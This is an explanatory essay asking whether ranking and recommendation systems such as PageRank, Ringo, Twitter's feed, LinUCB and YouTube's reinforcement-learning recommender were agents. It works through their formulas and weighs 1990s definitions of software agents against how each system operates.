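# Were ranking and recommendation algorithms agents before today's AI agents?

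## Five kinds of ranking and recommendation software

A ranker is software that puts a set of items in order, as a search engine does with web pages. A recommender selects items for a particular person, as a video site does when it fills that person's home page. Since the mid-1990s, such software has determined much of what people read, hear and watch online, without anyone approving the individual choices. "Agent" has lately come to mean a language model that works through a task in steps and picks its tools as it goes. The older ranking and recommendation software looks autonomous. It seems goal-directed, meaning that it reliably brings about one kind of result, usually clicks or viewing time, across varied circumstances. And it adapts, changing its behavior with experience. The questions are whether it really has these properties, and whether having them would be enough to make it an agent.

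Whether a ranking or recommendation algorithm was an agent depends largely on how it worked, and "the algorithm" can refer to software that works in quite different ways. Five systems cover most of the range. PageRank is a link ranker, which orders web pages by the links between them. Ringo, a music recommender from 1994, is a collaborative filter, which compares people's ratings. Twitter's feed, as the company published it in 2023, is an engagement predictor, which orders posts by the reactions they will probably get. LinUCB, which researchers designed to pick news stories for Yahoo's front page, is a contextual bandit. The fifth is a YouTube recommender that Google trained by reinforcement learning. The versions described here are the ones their makers documented, and all are now historical.

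The terms "policy" and "objective" help in comparing the five kinds. A system's policy is the rule that maps its inputs to what it shows. Its objective is the quantity that people build or train it to increase, such as clicks or watch time. Not all five kinds have an obvious objective.

### Links and ratings

Search engines that relied on keyword matching returned a great deal of junk in the mid-1990s, and some advertisers took measures to mislead them. Brin and Page (1998), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, proposed PageRank as part of the remedy, in a prototype that they called Google. The idea comes from academic citation. A link to a page counts in its favour, a link from an important page counts for more, and a page with many outgoing links spreads its weight thinly among them:

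PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [ PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ) ]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. Every page's value depends on other pages' values, so the software starts with a guess and applies the formula to all the pages repeatedly until the values settle. In a web of three pages where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A, they settle at about 1.16 for A, 0.64 for B and 1.19 for C. C has the highest value because both other pages link to it. A is close behind with only one incoming link because that link comes from C, which has no other outgoing links to split its value between.

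Brin and Page explained PageRank with a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links, now and then gets bored, and starts again on a random page. A page's PageRank is the chance that the surfer is on that page. However, the values from the printed formula add up to the number of pages (3 in the example), not to 1, so they must be divided by that number to give probabilities. Also, d is the chance that the surfer follows a link and 1 − d is the chance of boredom, although Brin and Page wrote that d was the chance of boredom.

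Computing PageRank for 26 million pages took a few hours on a medium-size workstation and was done before anyone typed a query. For each query, the search engine counted how often the query's words occurred in each matching page. It gave different weights to words in the title, in large type or in the text of links pointing to the page, and additional repetitions of a word eventually added little to the score. It then combined this text score with PageRank. The system observed the query and the text and links of the pages it had fetched, and it output an ordered list. The basic formula doesn't include anything about the person searching, though Brin and Page noted that one could personalise it by having the bored surfer always restart from a chosen page or group of pages.

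It is hard to find an objective in any of this. The software solves a set of equations, and no step of the calculation maximises a quantity. The developers wanted good results and did any optimising by hand. Brin and Page called setting the weights "something of a black art". A trusted user could grade the results of a search, and the system saved the grades. After each change to the ranking function, the developers checked how it had affected the graded searches.

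Ringo worked from people's tastes and knew nothing about the music itself. Shardanand and Maes (1995), in *Social Information Filtering*, described the system, which they opened to the public from the MIT Media Lab on 1 July 1994 (Maes also presented it as a software agent). A new user got a list of 125 artists and rated the familiar ones from 1, "pass the earplugs", to 7. Ringo then calculated how similar any two users were:

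r = Σ (X − 4)(Y − 4) / √[ Σ (X − 4)² × Σ (Y − 4)² ]

X and Y are the two people's ratings of an artist, and the sums run over the artists that both have rated. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, except that the midpoint of the scale, 4, replaces each person's average, so an artist adds to the similarity only if both people liked it or both disliked it. Suppose one user gives three artists 7, 6 and 2, and another gives them 6, 6 and 1. Their similarity is 16/17, or 0.94. A third user who gives the same artists 2, 3 and 6 has a similarity of −0.97 to the first. Ringo dropped everyone whose similarity to the user was below a threshold L, then predicted the user's rating of an artist by averaging the remaining people's ratings, weighted by similarity. If two people remain, with similarities of 0.94 and 0.70, and they gave a new artist 7 and 5, the prediction is 6.1.

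Shardanand and Maes tested this by hiding a fifth of the ratings in 1,000 people's profiles and having several algorithms predict them. The crudest method, which predicts every artist's average score for everybody, was off by 1.3 points on average. Its average error rose to 1.8 for strong opinions (ratings of 6 and above or 2 and below), which are the ones that matter to someone looking for music. The formula above, with L at 0.6, reduced these errors to 1.1 and 1.2, and it could produce a prediction for 91% of the hidden ratings.

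So Ringo had something like an objective, which was to predict accurately. But the program took averages and had no step that searched for greater accuracy. The researchers did that searching when they compared four algorithms and tried out thresholds.

### Predicted reactions

Ratings take effort, and most people give few of them. Social networks work from what people do anyway: like, reply, share, or mark a post as uninteresting. On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the code behind its feed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* and found a standard design of the kind most major platforms used. For each post that might appear in a user's feed, machine-learned models estimated the probability of each kind of reaction. The ranker multiplied each probability by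 a weight and added up the results:

score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Posts with higher scores went higher in the feed. The models learned the probabilities from records of how users had reacted to earlier posts, and the company set the weights. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics relayed a reading of the weights by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. In his reading, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75 retweets.

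In an invented example, one post has a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a retweet and a 0.1% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.027, or about 0.15. Another post has a 5% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a retweet, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a reply that the author answers. Its score is 0.025 + 0.005 + 0.27 + 0.15, or 0.45. The second post ranks higher, although the user is a quarter as likely to like it.

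The formula also gave heavy weight to negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet". It apparently had no term for passive behaviour such as pausing over a post. Narayanan approved of both choices. A separate rule multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by two to four. He warned against reading that as two to four times the audience, because reach depends on how users respond to the posts they see and how the feed then adjusts to those responses.

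Twitter's models learned to predict engagement, so a correct forecast that a user will ignore a post is as good as a correct forecast of a like. The forecasts raise engagement only when the next step sorts the posts so that high scores come first. Anyone who attributes a goal to the feed has to decide whether the goal belongs to the models, to the sorting rule, or to the people who chose the weights.

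Large platforms in 2026 still rank feeds by predicted reactions, now with much larger models. X, formerly Twitter, released a description of its code in January (on the 20th, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*). In that description, a transformer adapted from the Grok language model predicts the reactions, and no hand-engineered features remain. X's May 2026 version still uses a weighted combination of the predictions.

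### Learning by trying things out

An engagement predictor learns from reactions to posts that users saw. It gets no evidence about posts that ranked too low to appear, and new items have no record. A contextual bandit deals with this by showing some items partly to learn how users react to them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and less-tried machines that might pay better. "Contextual" means that the odds depend on who is playing.

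Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, designed LinUCB for the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. Human editors kept a small pool of articles, which they refreshed hourly. The algorithm's task was to choose which article to feature for each visitor. It assumes that the chance of a click is a linear function of the visitor's features x, six numbers in this case, five of which recorded how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of users. For every article in the pool it computes

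θ̂ᵀx + α √( xᵀA⁻¹x )

and it shows the article with the highest total. The first term is the estimated chance of a click, with coefficients θ̂ fitted to earlier visitors' responses to that article. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A accumulates the features of everyone who has already seen the article, so the bonus shrinks as evidence comes in, and the constant α sets how heavily uncertainty counts. After each display the algorithm adds xxᵀ to A. If the visitor clicked, it also adds x to a running total b. The new coefficients are then A⁻¹b.

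The formula is easier to follow with a single feature that always equals 1. For an article displayed n times, the estimate is then the number of clicks divided by n + 1, and the bonus is α divided by the square root of n + 1. With α = 0.5, an article with 10 clicks in 99 displays scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Another with no clicks in 3 displays scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so LinUCB shows it instead. After eight more displays without a click, its score falls to 0.144, and LinUCB switches to the first article.

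Li and colleagues tested LinUCB, whose objective was to maximize total clicks, on logs rather than live visitors. In May 2009, Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random slice of its traffic. The researchers replayed this record event by event. If LinUCB picked the article the visitor had seen, they kept the event and let the algorithm learn from the response; otherwise they discarded it. With K articles in the pool, they kept about one event in K. Over a week's log of about 36 million events, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a simple bandit that ignored the visitor's features and explored at random. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shared information between articles did 20.1% better than the same simple bandit.

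Reinforcement learning, unlike the bandit, allows for the possibility that an action can change the situation in which the next one is taken. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) described a recommender of this kind in use at YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. They wrote of "building RL agents", but "agent" is the technical term in reinforcement learning for whatever selects the actions, so their use of the word doesn't settle whether the recommender was an agent in a broader sense.

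The system observes a user's history, the videos that YouTube recommended and what the user did with them. A neural network condenses the history into a list of numbers, the user state s. The policy then assigns every video a in a catalogue of millions a probability:

π(a|s) = exp(s·vₐ / T) / Σ exp(s·v / T)

The vector vₐ is a learned description of the video, the sum runs over the whole catalogue, and T, normally 1, controls how far the probabilities spread out. The objective is the expected total of rewards over a stretch of use. A reward reflects activity such as clicks and watch time, and a recommendation that the user does not click earns zero. Training follows REINFORCE, an older algorithm whose principle is simple: make an action more probable in proportion to the reward R that came after it. In Chen and colleagues' version the parameters move in the direction

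Σ [ π(a|s) / β(a|s) ] × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the parameters that most increases the probability of the action. The fraction in front is there because the logs record the choices of earlier policies, β, and not those of the policy in training. Chen and colleagues showed with a toy case why this matters. Ten items have rewards of 1 to 10, and the old policy showed the worst items most. Without the fraction the learner ends up favouring the middling items, which combine a fair reward with a fair number of appearances, and it gives the best item a probability below 5%. With the fraction it finds the best item. In production they capped the fraction at about 20, since a video that the old policies had hardly ever shown could otherwise dominate the training on the strength of one lucky click. They also added a factor for the fact that users see a whole page of videos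 at once. It stops pushing a video up once the video is likely enough to make the page, which leaves room for others.

The gains in live tests were small, as is typical for a mature product. Adding some randomness to the choices and training on the results raised viewing time by 0.07%. The correction for old policies did not significantly change viewing time, but users watched 0.53% more videos. The whole-page factor then raised viewing time by 0.85%, though users watched slightly fewer videos. Each improvement became the baseline for the next test, so the effects do not add up to a total, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out.

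The YouTube system was one of many candidate generators, which bears on any claim about its agency. It selected candidate videos, and a separate ranking model scored them before any were shown to users.

### What changes, and when

A platform's deployed ranker is a fixed model that answers requests between updates. Usually, a learning process logs users' responses, retrains the model and puts the new version into service. People who say that "the algorithm learns" usually mean this process, not the fixed model that picks each video. The five systems differ in how often the policy changes and in how their own output feeds back into them.

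| System | When the policy changes | How output affects later input |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | When the operators crawl the web again and recompute, or edit the weights | Slowly: people link to pages they have found, and site owners chase a higher rank |
| Ringo | The formula stays fixed; the stored ratings grow with use | Users rate artists that Ringo has suggested |
| Twitter's feed | When engineers retrain the models or edit the weights | Reactions to displayed posts become training data |
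| LinUCB | After each response in the traffic set aside for learning | Each response updates the estimate for the article on display |
| YouTube's recommender | When a new version goes live, after many parameter updates | Responses to recommendations become training data |

YouTube shows the separation between learning and deployment most clearly. Chen and colleagues stressed that their learner had no real-time control of the recommender. Data arrived every several hours, and the learner updated its parameters many times before a new version went live. Between releases, the deployed model was as fixed as PageRank. It could still respond to a user's latest click, because the network computed the user state from a history that included the click, but its policy stayed the same. If adaptation means a change in the policy as a result of experience, then a feed that fills with cooking videos ten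 minutes after someone watches one has not necessarily adapted.

LinUCB nearly merges learning with choosing articles, since the update after each response is part of the algorithm. Even so, Li and colleagues expected Yahoo to separate the two in practice. A small "learning bucket" of visitors would see the exploratory choices, and everyone else would fall into a "deployment bucket", where the site showed the article with the best current estimate. Most visitors would then use a system that didn't experiment on them but applied what it had learned from others.

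Ringo is harder to classify because its recommendations improved even though its formula never changed. Users wrote in to complain during its first weeks, but Shardanand and Maes reported that as membership grew, users began to call it "unnervingly accurate". Recommendations also improved for individual users. The first suggestions were often poor, but rating the suggested artists changed which other users counted as similar, and the suggestions improved after a round or two. Whether this was a change in Ringo's policy depends on whether the stored ratings are part of the policy or input to it, and both descriptions fit the program. Under the first, every new rating changed the policy, so Ringo adapted constantly, while under the second it adapted no more than a calculator does when someone enters different numbers.

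PageRank does not log responses and retrain on them, but its rankings affect its later inputs by changing what other people do. Brin and Page already knew of numerous companies that specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. Ranking by links gives such companies a reason to produce links, which the next crawl collects. The ranking therefore changes the web it measures, but no part of the software detects that the ranking caused the change.

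A tighter loop can distort what a system learns. Chen and colleagues described a "rich get richer" effect, in which a newly trained policy nominates a video mainly because the previous policy nominated it often. After they corrected for the old policies' choices, the share of nominations going to videos outside the top ranks nearly tripled.

### Two senses of autonomy

Shardanand and Maes wrote that Ringo could weigh thousands of people and thousands of items "autonomously and automatically", meaning that no person had to do it. In this weak sense, a system is autonomous if it runs without a person deciding each output. All five systems meet this definition, and so does a vending machine. People can still have a good deal of control over such a system's inputs and settings. Yahoo's editors chose the pool of articles, and Twitter's engineers adjusted the weights so often that they stored them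 separately from the code.

The stronger sense is self-starting action, where a system acts or changes its state without being called. Deployed rankers do poorly by this standard. They return a list when a query arrives or score posts when a user opens the app, and they do nothing without a request. Ringo's server ran once an hour to process its mail, but it sent no replies if no one had written. The closest it came to making contact unprompted was a periodic newsletter, which users had to subscribe to.

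The software around the rankers comes closer to starting itself. Google's crawler contacted more than half a million web servers without any searcher asking it to, and once filled an online game with garbage messages by trying to crawl it. Without any viewer requesting it, YouTube's learning process trained continuously on new events during the experiments, with a lag of less than 24 hours. Both start themselves from the user's point of view, but to the engineers who launched the crawl and set up the training pipeline, they are scheduled jobs. If a schedule counts as a call, very little software starts itself. Otherwise, several of these systems have parts that start themselves, but those parts are the crawler and the training cycle, not the component that chooses what people see.

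### Horizon

An objective's horizon is how far ahead it counts results. A system that counts only the next response is myopic. Suppose a recommender can show item A or item B. Users click on A with probability 0.10, and seeing A doesn't change the chance of a click in the next round. They click on B with probability 0.08, but seeing B raises the chance of a click in the next round from 0.10 to 0.15.

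If only one round counts, A wins, 0.10 to 0.08. Over two rounds A brings 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 expected clicks and B brings 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23, so B wins. An objective can also discount the second round, multiplying it by some weight γ between 0 and 1. Then B wins when

0.08 + 0.15γ > 0.10 + 0.10γ

which holds whenever γ is greater than 0.4.

The items and users are the same in every version of the calculation, and only the objective differs. B's whole advantage comes from its effect on the user, and the sum is the same whether B is the first episode of a good series or the start of a habit the user will regret. A system with a longer horizon therefore has a reason to prefer items that change people, but only in the sense that they score higher on its objective. Experiments are needed to show whether real recommenders change people in this way.

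The example does not apply to PageRank or Ringo, because their calculations have no rounds. If clicks were the only reaction that counted, Twitter's weighted sum would choose A, because each term covers only reactions to the post being scored. The largest weight is for a reply that the post's author answers, which is one step beyond the user's own action but still a reaction to the same post.

LinUCB looks ahead in one way. Li and colleagues wanted to maximise clicks "in the long run", and the uncertainty bonus gives up a likely click now for information that should bring more clicks later through better estimates. But in LinUCB's model, the chance of a click depends only on the current visitor and the current article, with no term for how an article affects the visitor's future behaviour. If B made someone more likely to click the next day, LinUCB would treat that visitor as likely to click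 and give B no credit. Once it had learned the two click rates, it would show A.

The YouTube recommender could choose B, since the reward R that follows a recommendation includes what the user does afterwards, over a period that can be set. Chen and colleagues wrote of users' "long term satisfaction", but they added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. If the second round comes the same evening, B's extra clicks count. If it comes the next day, they don't, and A again has the higher reward. Their live experiments don't show how much difference even this horizon made, because the old and new models in each test used the same reward function. The measured gains came from better correction and exploration.

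*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), by a group mostly from Google and YouTube, applied reinforcement learning to long-term engagement in recommenders that show several items at a time. Researchers are also still developing the method that Chen and colleagues used. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) sets the horizon at a single session of use, and its learner, like YouTube's in 2018, trains entirely on logs of what earlier policies showed.

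## Recommenders as the software agents of the 1990s

Many of the people who built the first recommenders called them agents. Pattie Maes, who developed Ringo with Upendra Shardanand, ran a research group on software agents at the MIT Media Lab. In July 1994, the month Ringo opened to the public, she published *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, which presented prototype agents for scheduling meetings, handling e-mail, filtering news and choosing entertainment. In *Silicon Snake Oil*, Clifford Stoll quoted her view that Ringo might have the best potential of these agents to become the next "killer application".

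The article described the entertainment agent's method in terms of many small agents. According to the summary in Brandeis University's lecture notes *Agents*, each user has an agent that memorises the user's likes and dislikes, looks for other agents with correlated tastes and accepts their recommendations. In their paper on Ringo, however, Shardanand and Maes wrote only of a "system", with one central server and a database of profiles. Ringo had 2,100 users by September 1994, so it could be described as 2,100 agents consulting one another or as a single program taking weighted averages, and the arithmetic would be the same. Maes's usage is good evidence that the label came naturally to a builder of recommenders, but weak evidence about whether the software was an agent.

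In 1995 she defined a software agent broadly, as a process in the world of computers and networks that can "operate autonomously to fulfill a set of tasks", according to MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*. Some agents would work for one person, and others, which she called "task bots", would serve everyone on a network. One of her examples of a task bot was a program that indexes the World Wide Web, so her definition also covered search engines.

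Maes was more specific in a 1997 debate with Ben Shneiderman, a user-interface specialist, published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. She said software agents differ from ordinary software in being personalised, proactive, long-lived and adaptive. Ringo was certainly personalised, and its server kept running while users did other things. Its suggestions changed as users rated more artists, which was probably enough for Maes to call it adaptive. But it was hardly proactive, since it did little more than reply to users' emails. Firefly, the commercial service that grew out of Ringo, has a better claim to being proactive. Maes said that it told users about other people they might want to talk to and alerted them when something of interest had changed.

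In *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article for *Scientific American*, Maes wrote that an ideal agent knows its goal and strives to achieve it. She conceded that the agents then on sale "barely justify the name". Most of them just followed rules that their users had written.

Other researchers adopted the label. In the 2001 survey *Interface agents*, Middleton classed recommenders as a kind of "social agent", meaning an agent that shares information with other agents. In 2003, Miquel Montaner, Beatriz López and Josep Lluís de la Rosa published a taxonomy of 37 "recommender agents" on the internet.

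One of the 37 came from a group that had rejected the label "agent". *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) described a film recommender at the research company Bellcore, with more than 55,000 ratings from 291 users. The group wanted recommendations to come "from people not a black box machine or so-called 'agent'". Each reply therefore listed the viewers whose tastes were most similar to the user's, often with their e-mail addresses, and users could choose whose ratings to draw on. Ringo kept the other users anonymous, but both programs found people with similar ratings and predicted from them. The two groups chose opposite labels even though they agreed that the recommendations came from other people. Maes told Edge that agents need not be smart and can simply let people benefit from the intelligence of others.

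The word "agent" then went out of fashion. Jameson (2008), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, recalled that systems which adapt to their users had gone by many names, including "software agents" and "intelligent agents", and that "personalization" became popular from the late 1990s, especially for commercial products. His first example was Amazon, which used a form of collaborative filtering to recommend products. Maes's own company had started as Agents, Inc. and was called Firefly by the time of the debate. These changes in name didn't reflect a discovery that recommenders weren't agents, but they do explain why "agent" could sound like a new idea when the word came back with language models.

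### A definition that every program meets

The best-known definition of the period comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. All five systems easily meet this definition. For example, PageRank perceives links and acts by assigning values, and Twitter's feed perceives a user's history and acts by ordering posts.

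Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that every other program can qualify as an agent too. This follows if the environment is whatever provides a program's input and receives its output, receiving input counts as perceiving, and producing output counts as acting. A program that sorts a list of names is then an agent, because it perceives the unsorted list and acts by printing the sorted one. Separating agents from other programs requires restricting what counts as an environment, as sensing or as acting.

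Russell and Norvig could reply that they never meant their definition to separate agents from non-agents. They called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". That is reasonable for a textbook, but it means nobody can settle whether recommenders were agents by citing the definition.

### Franklin and Graesser's test

Franklin and Graesser went through a dozen or so definitions, trying several of them on a payroll program, and then proposed their own. It has five parts:

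- An autonomous agent is "situated within and a part of an environment". Change the environment and it may stop being an agent, as a robot that can only see does in the dark.
- It senses that environment and acts on it. Nobody else has to feed it input, or interpret and use its output.
- It does so "over time", as a continuing process.
- It pursues "its own agenda". The agenda need not originate with the agent. Animals have evolved drives, while software has goals that someone designed into it.
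- It acts so as to affect what it senses in the future.

The payroll program takes in hours and rates and puts out payments, so in a loose sense it senses and acts. It does not qualify as an agent because its output would not normally affect what it senses later. It also runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again".

An ordinary spell checker fails to qualify as an agent for the same reasons. Franklin and Graesser thought a spell checker that watched a person type and corrected mistakes on the fly "might well be an agent". The two could use the same dictionary and rules, so whether a program is an agent depends on how it is connected to its surroundings. This is also true of recommenders. Ringo's predictions could affect people's later ratings on the live server, but not when Shardanand and Maes tested its formula on ratings they had hidden.

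A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it will sense next, and it goes on doing this for years. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result, remarking, "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." The thermostat qualifies even though its policy never changes, so their definition does not require adaptation. They listed learning as optional, along with mobility and personality.

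Franklin and Graesser also said that every agent by their definition is "goal-oriented", meaning that it does not simply act in response to the environment. That is inconsistent with calling a thermostat an agent, because a thermostat only responds to its environment. The thermostat may not be an agent, but it seems more likely that their explanation of "goal-oriented" is too strong, because the definition itself requires only an agenda.

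### The five systems on this test

Whether a system's output affects what it later senses depends on how broadly "affects" is read. If any causal path counts, all five systems pass, even PageRank, whose rankings influence the links that people add before the next crawl. But the payroll program then passes too, because an employee who is paid too little may resign and be missing from next month's input. Franklin and Graesser excluded such cases with the word "normally", and PageRank's path through other people's decisions is about as indirect.

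The phrase "so as to" suggests a narrower reading, in which a system qualifies only if its output is suited to producing particular later input. LinUCB qualifies most clearly, because its uncertainty bonus favors articles with little response data in order to collect more. Twitter's feed ranks posts by the reactions they are likely to get, and users' actual reactions become training data. The YouTube recommender's reward includes what users do in the hours after a recommendation.

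Ringo also passes the test, because Shardanand and Maes designed the list of 125 artists that it sent to new users to draw out ratings that the formula could use. Part of the list came from the artists people rated most often, which ensured that a new profile would overlap with existing ones. The rest came from the database at random, so that no artist was left out. Only PageRank fails, because its calculation doesn't take into account the links that an ordering might attract.

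The five systems have more trouble meeting the criterion of continuous running. Deployed rankers run only when called, just as the payroll program does. Ringo's server processed its mail once an hour, about 20 messages at a time. Franklin and Graesser had asked whether IBM's definition of an agent would include a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month, and Ringo's mail server differs from that program mainly in running more often.

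Each of LinUCB's choices uses running totals that its own earlier choices helped to produce, so its separate calls add up to one continuing process, much as a thermostat's separate switchings do. Twitter's feed and the YouTube recommender have that kind of continuity only if one counts the learning process along with the deployed ranker. Heavy traffic is a weaker argument for calling LinUCB an agent. Yahoo's log of 36 million events in a week works out at about 60 a second, so a system like LinUCB would hardly ever be idle, but nobody would call a payroll program an agent because it had enough customers to keep it constantly busy.

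The YouTube recommender also conflicts with Franklin and Graesser's requirement that no other entity be needed to use an agent's output, because it selected candidates for a separate ranking model. They discussed a similar arrangement in agents built in layers, where only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts, and thought it unlikely that such an agent could be divided into several smaller agents. By the same reasoning, the agent at YouTube would be the whole recommendation system, including the ranking model.

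LinUCB therefore passes, and so do Twitter's and YouTube's recommenders if we count the learning process as part of each system. Ringo passes if running hourly is continuous enough. PageRank fails, and it has no obvious objective, so it is also hard to say what its agenda would be.

### Choosing by expected utility

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) gave a more demanding version of the 1990s case in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. They adapted Russell and Norvig's account of learning agents to define an intelligent software agent as any program that one can describe as having a model of its environment, using the model to take actions that achieve its goals, and gathering information to update it. Thermostats no longer qualify, because they have no model to update.

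The user is part of the environment. In each round the agent chooses an action, such as recommending a video. The user responds, and the response both reveals something about the user and determines how good the choice was for the agent. Then the cycle repeats. In the simplest version, the agent gives every available action a a score:

EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the present state of the environment and sⱼ is a state that might follow. P is the probability of sⱼ if the agent takes action a, and U is how much the result is worth to the agent. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the largest sum.

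Burr and colleagues' main example is a recommender whose goal is to maximise expected click-through rate, the probability that users will click. If a click has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0, the expected utility of showing a video is the probability of a click. Given three videos with click probabilities of 4%, 7% and 5%, the agent shows the one with 7%.

Their other example is online advertising, where clicks have different prices. Suppose one advertiser pays $1 a click and the user has a 2% chance of clicking, while another pays 50 cents and the chance is 5%. Showing the first advert earns 2 cents on average and showing the second earns 2.5 cents, so the agent shows the second. The probabilities are the agent's beliefs and the prices express its goal, and either can change without the other.

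Twitter's feed fits the formula almost exactly. Its machine-learned models estimate the probabilities of likes, replies and other reactions, and the company's weights serve as the utilities, so a post's score is the expected utility of showing it. Burr and colleagues wrote that the designer chooses an artificial agent's utility function and keeps it fixed, while the agent's beliefs may be learned. On this view, the feed's goal is in the weights and belongs to the system, even though people at Twitter chose it.

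LinUCB and the YouTube recommender fit the formula less well, although LinUCB has the strongest claim of the five to being an agent on Franklin and Graesser's test. LinUCB's uncertainty bonus can lead it to pass over the article with the best chance of a click, which is wrong if only the expected clicks from that display count. The YouTube recommender assigns probabilities to videos directly, without predicting what each recommendation would lead to. Burr and colleagues allowed for such cases, calling the formula an idealisation and noting that many modern systems estimate an action's reward without modelling its consequences. They compared this to using a rule of thumb.

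That flexibility makes the account realistic, but also easy to satisfy. A program qualifies if someone *can describe* it as having a model and goals. Ringo's stored ratings could count as its model of users' tastes, and predicted enjoyment as its utility. Even PageRank has data about the web and updates them with every crawl, although it doesn't use them to predict the effects of a ranking. Burr and colleagues counted some video games and fitness trackers as agents.

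They did hold firmly that recommenders are agents in the sense of making decisions that accord with preferences and are based on a representation of the environment. They stayed neutral on whether recommenders are also moral agents, as recommenders would be under a definition that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004.

### An old field with a new name

If recommenders were the software agents of the 1990s, language-model agents are a recent addition to a class of software that researchers have studied for decades. Botti (2025) argued in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for what the field already called intelligent agents. The psychologist Albert Bandura had used "agentic" in 1986 for people's capacity to act intentionally and control their circumstances. By the mid-1990s, computer scientists had settled on four properties of an intelligent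 agent: autonomy, timely reaction to changes, initiative in pursuing goals, and the ability to interact with other agents or people. Researchers held conferences on the subject, and from 1996 a standards body worked on protocols for communication between agents. Botti complained that people who treat the idea as new are likely to repeat earlier work.

The history supports him, and it refutes the argument that recommenders can't be agents because the term belongs to language models. It doesn't establish that recommenders met the older standard. Of the four properties, initiative is the doubtful one. The five systems are autonomous in that they run unattended, and they respond to changes in what users do, though some respond slowly. But a deployed ranker that does nothing until a request arrives shows little initiative, unless choosing what to show counts. Maes treated taking the initiative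 as one of the main differences between agents and ordinary software, so critics did not add this requirement later.

### If a thermostat is an agent

One objection is that a definition of "agent" broad enough to include thermostats tells us little about recommenders. Someone who asks whether YouTube's recommender was an agent presumably wants to know whether it had more agency than a thermostat.

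Franklin and Graesser admitted that their class of agents was probably too large to be useful as it stood. They treated their definition as a starting point, much as mathematicians define a very general kind of space and then add conditions to pick out the kinds worth proving theorems about. Researchers can add learning or planning to the basic definition to define learning agents or planning agents.

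This works as a defence of the definition, which excludes the payroll program and the ordinary spell checker and separates PageRank from LinUCB because of how they work. It is a weaker defence of the claim that recommenders were agents. If "agent" covers so much, the interesting disagreements are about the added conditions, and people who deny that recommenders were agents usually have some such condition in mind. LinUCB, for example, was a learning agent on Franklin and Graesser's scheme but not a planning agent, since it never considered a sequence of actions.

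### If "agent" was a misleading metaphor

Shneiderman had a different complaint, that talk of agents led designers to neglect the interface. He had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at what they want and see the result at once. He praised Firefly and its collaborative filtering. "But as a user, I can't find the agents on the Firefly Web site", he said. The only mention of agents he had found there was in the company's old name.

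Maes replied that the most successful agents were nearly invisible. Firefly had no animated character, but a program still monitored each user's preferences and made suggestions without being asked. This fairly answers the claim that there was no agent to find. She was less convincing about her earlier views. Shneiderman read out her prediction that agents would appear as living entities with facial expressions, and she said he was quoting her group's separate work on animated characters. But a nearly identical sentence appears in *Intelligent Software*, where Maes was writing about software agents.

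By the end of the debate, Shneiderman and Maes hardly disagreed about the software. Shneiderman conceded that adaptive algorithms could be valuable "below the table", as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. He compared them to the programs that adjust a car engine to the temperature and fuel mixture while the driver just presses the pedal. By Franklin and Graesser's definition, the engine controller would have been an agent. Shneiderman thought that the word added nothing to the description and made people forget who was responsible. Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a sort of agent, but when an acquaintance took blurred photographs with it, Shneiderman divided the blame among himself, the acquaintance and perhaps the manufacturer. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, and she didn't see how the problem differed from that of software in general.

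Jaron Lanier, who popularised the term "virtual reality", made the most radical objection in *Agents of Alienation* (1995). He argued that an "agent" differs from an ordinary filter program only in the psychology of the user. In his account, people defer to a program because they believe it is smart. They begin to think of it as a person, then of themselves as something like the program, and end up limiting their behaviour to the categories it can represent. His evidence was mostly his own observation, such as seeing owners of Apple's Newton handheld computer contort themselves to make its "smart" features look good.

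His test was to give users a way to see and edit the profile that a program keeps on them. He predicted that they would then stop regarding the program as autonomous: "You have murdered the agent by exposing its murky guts to sunlight." In *My Problem with Agents*, an essay for *Wired*, he applied the idea to music. A listener can type a query for the music they want, or a program can construct the query from what they have been playing. The program seems like an agent only as long as the listener doesn't see how it does this.

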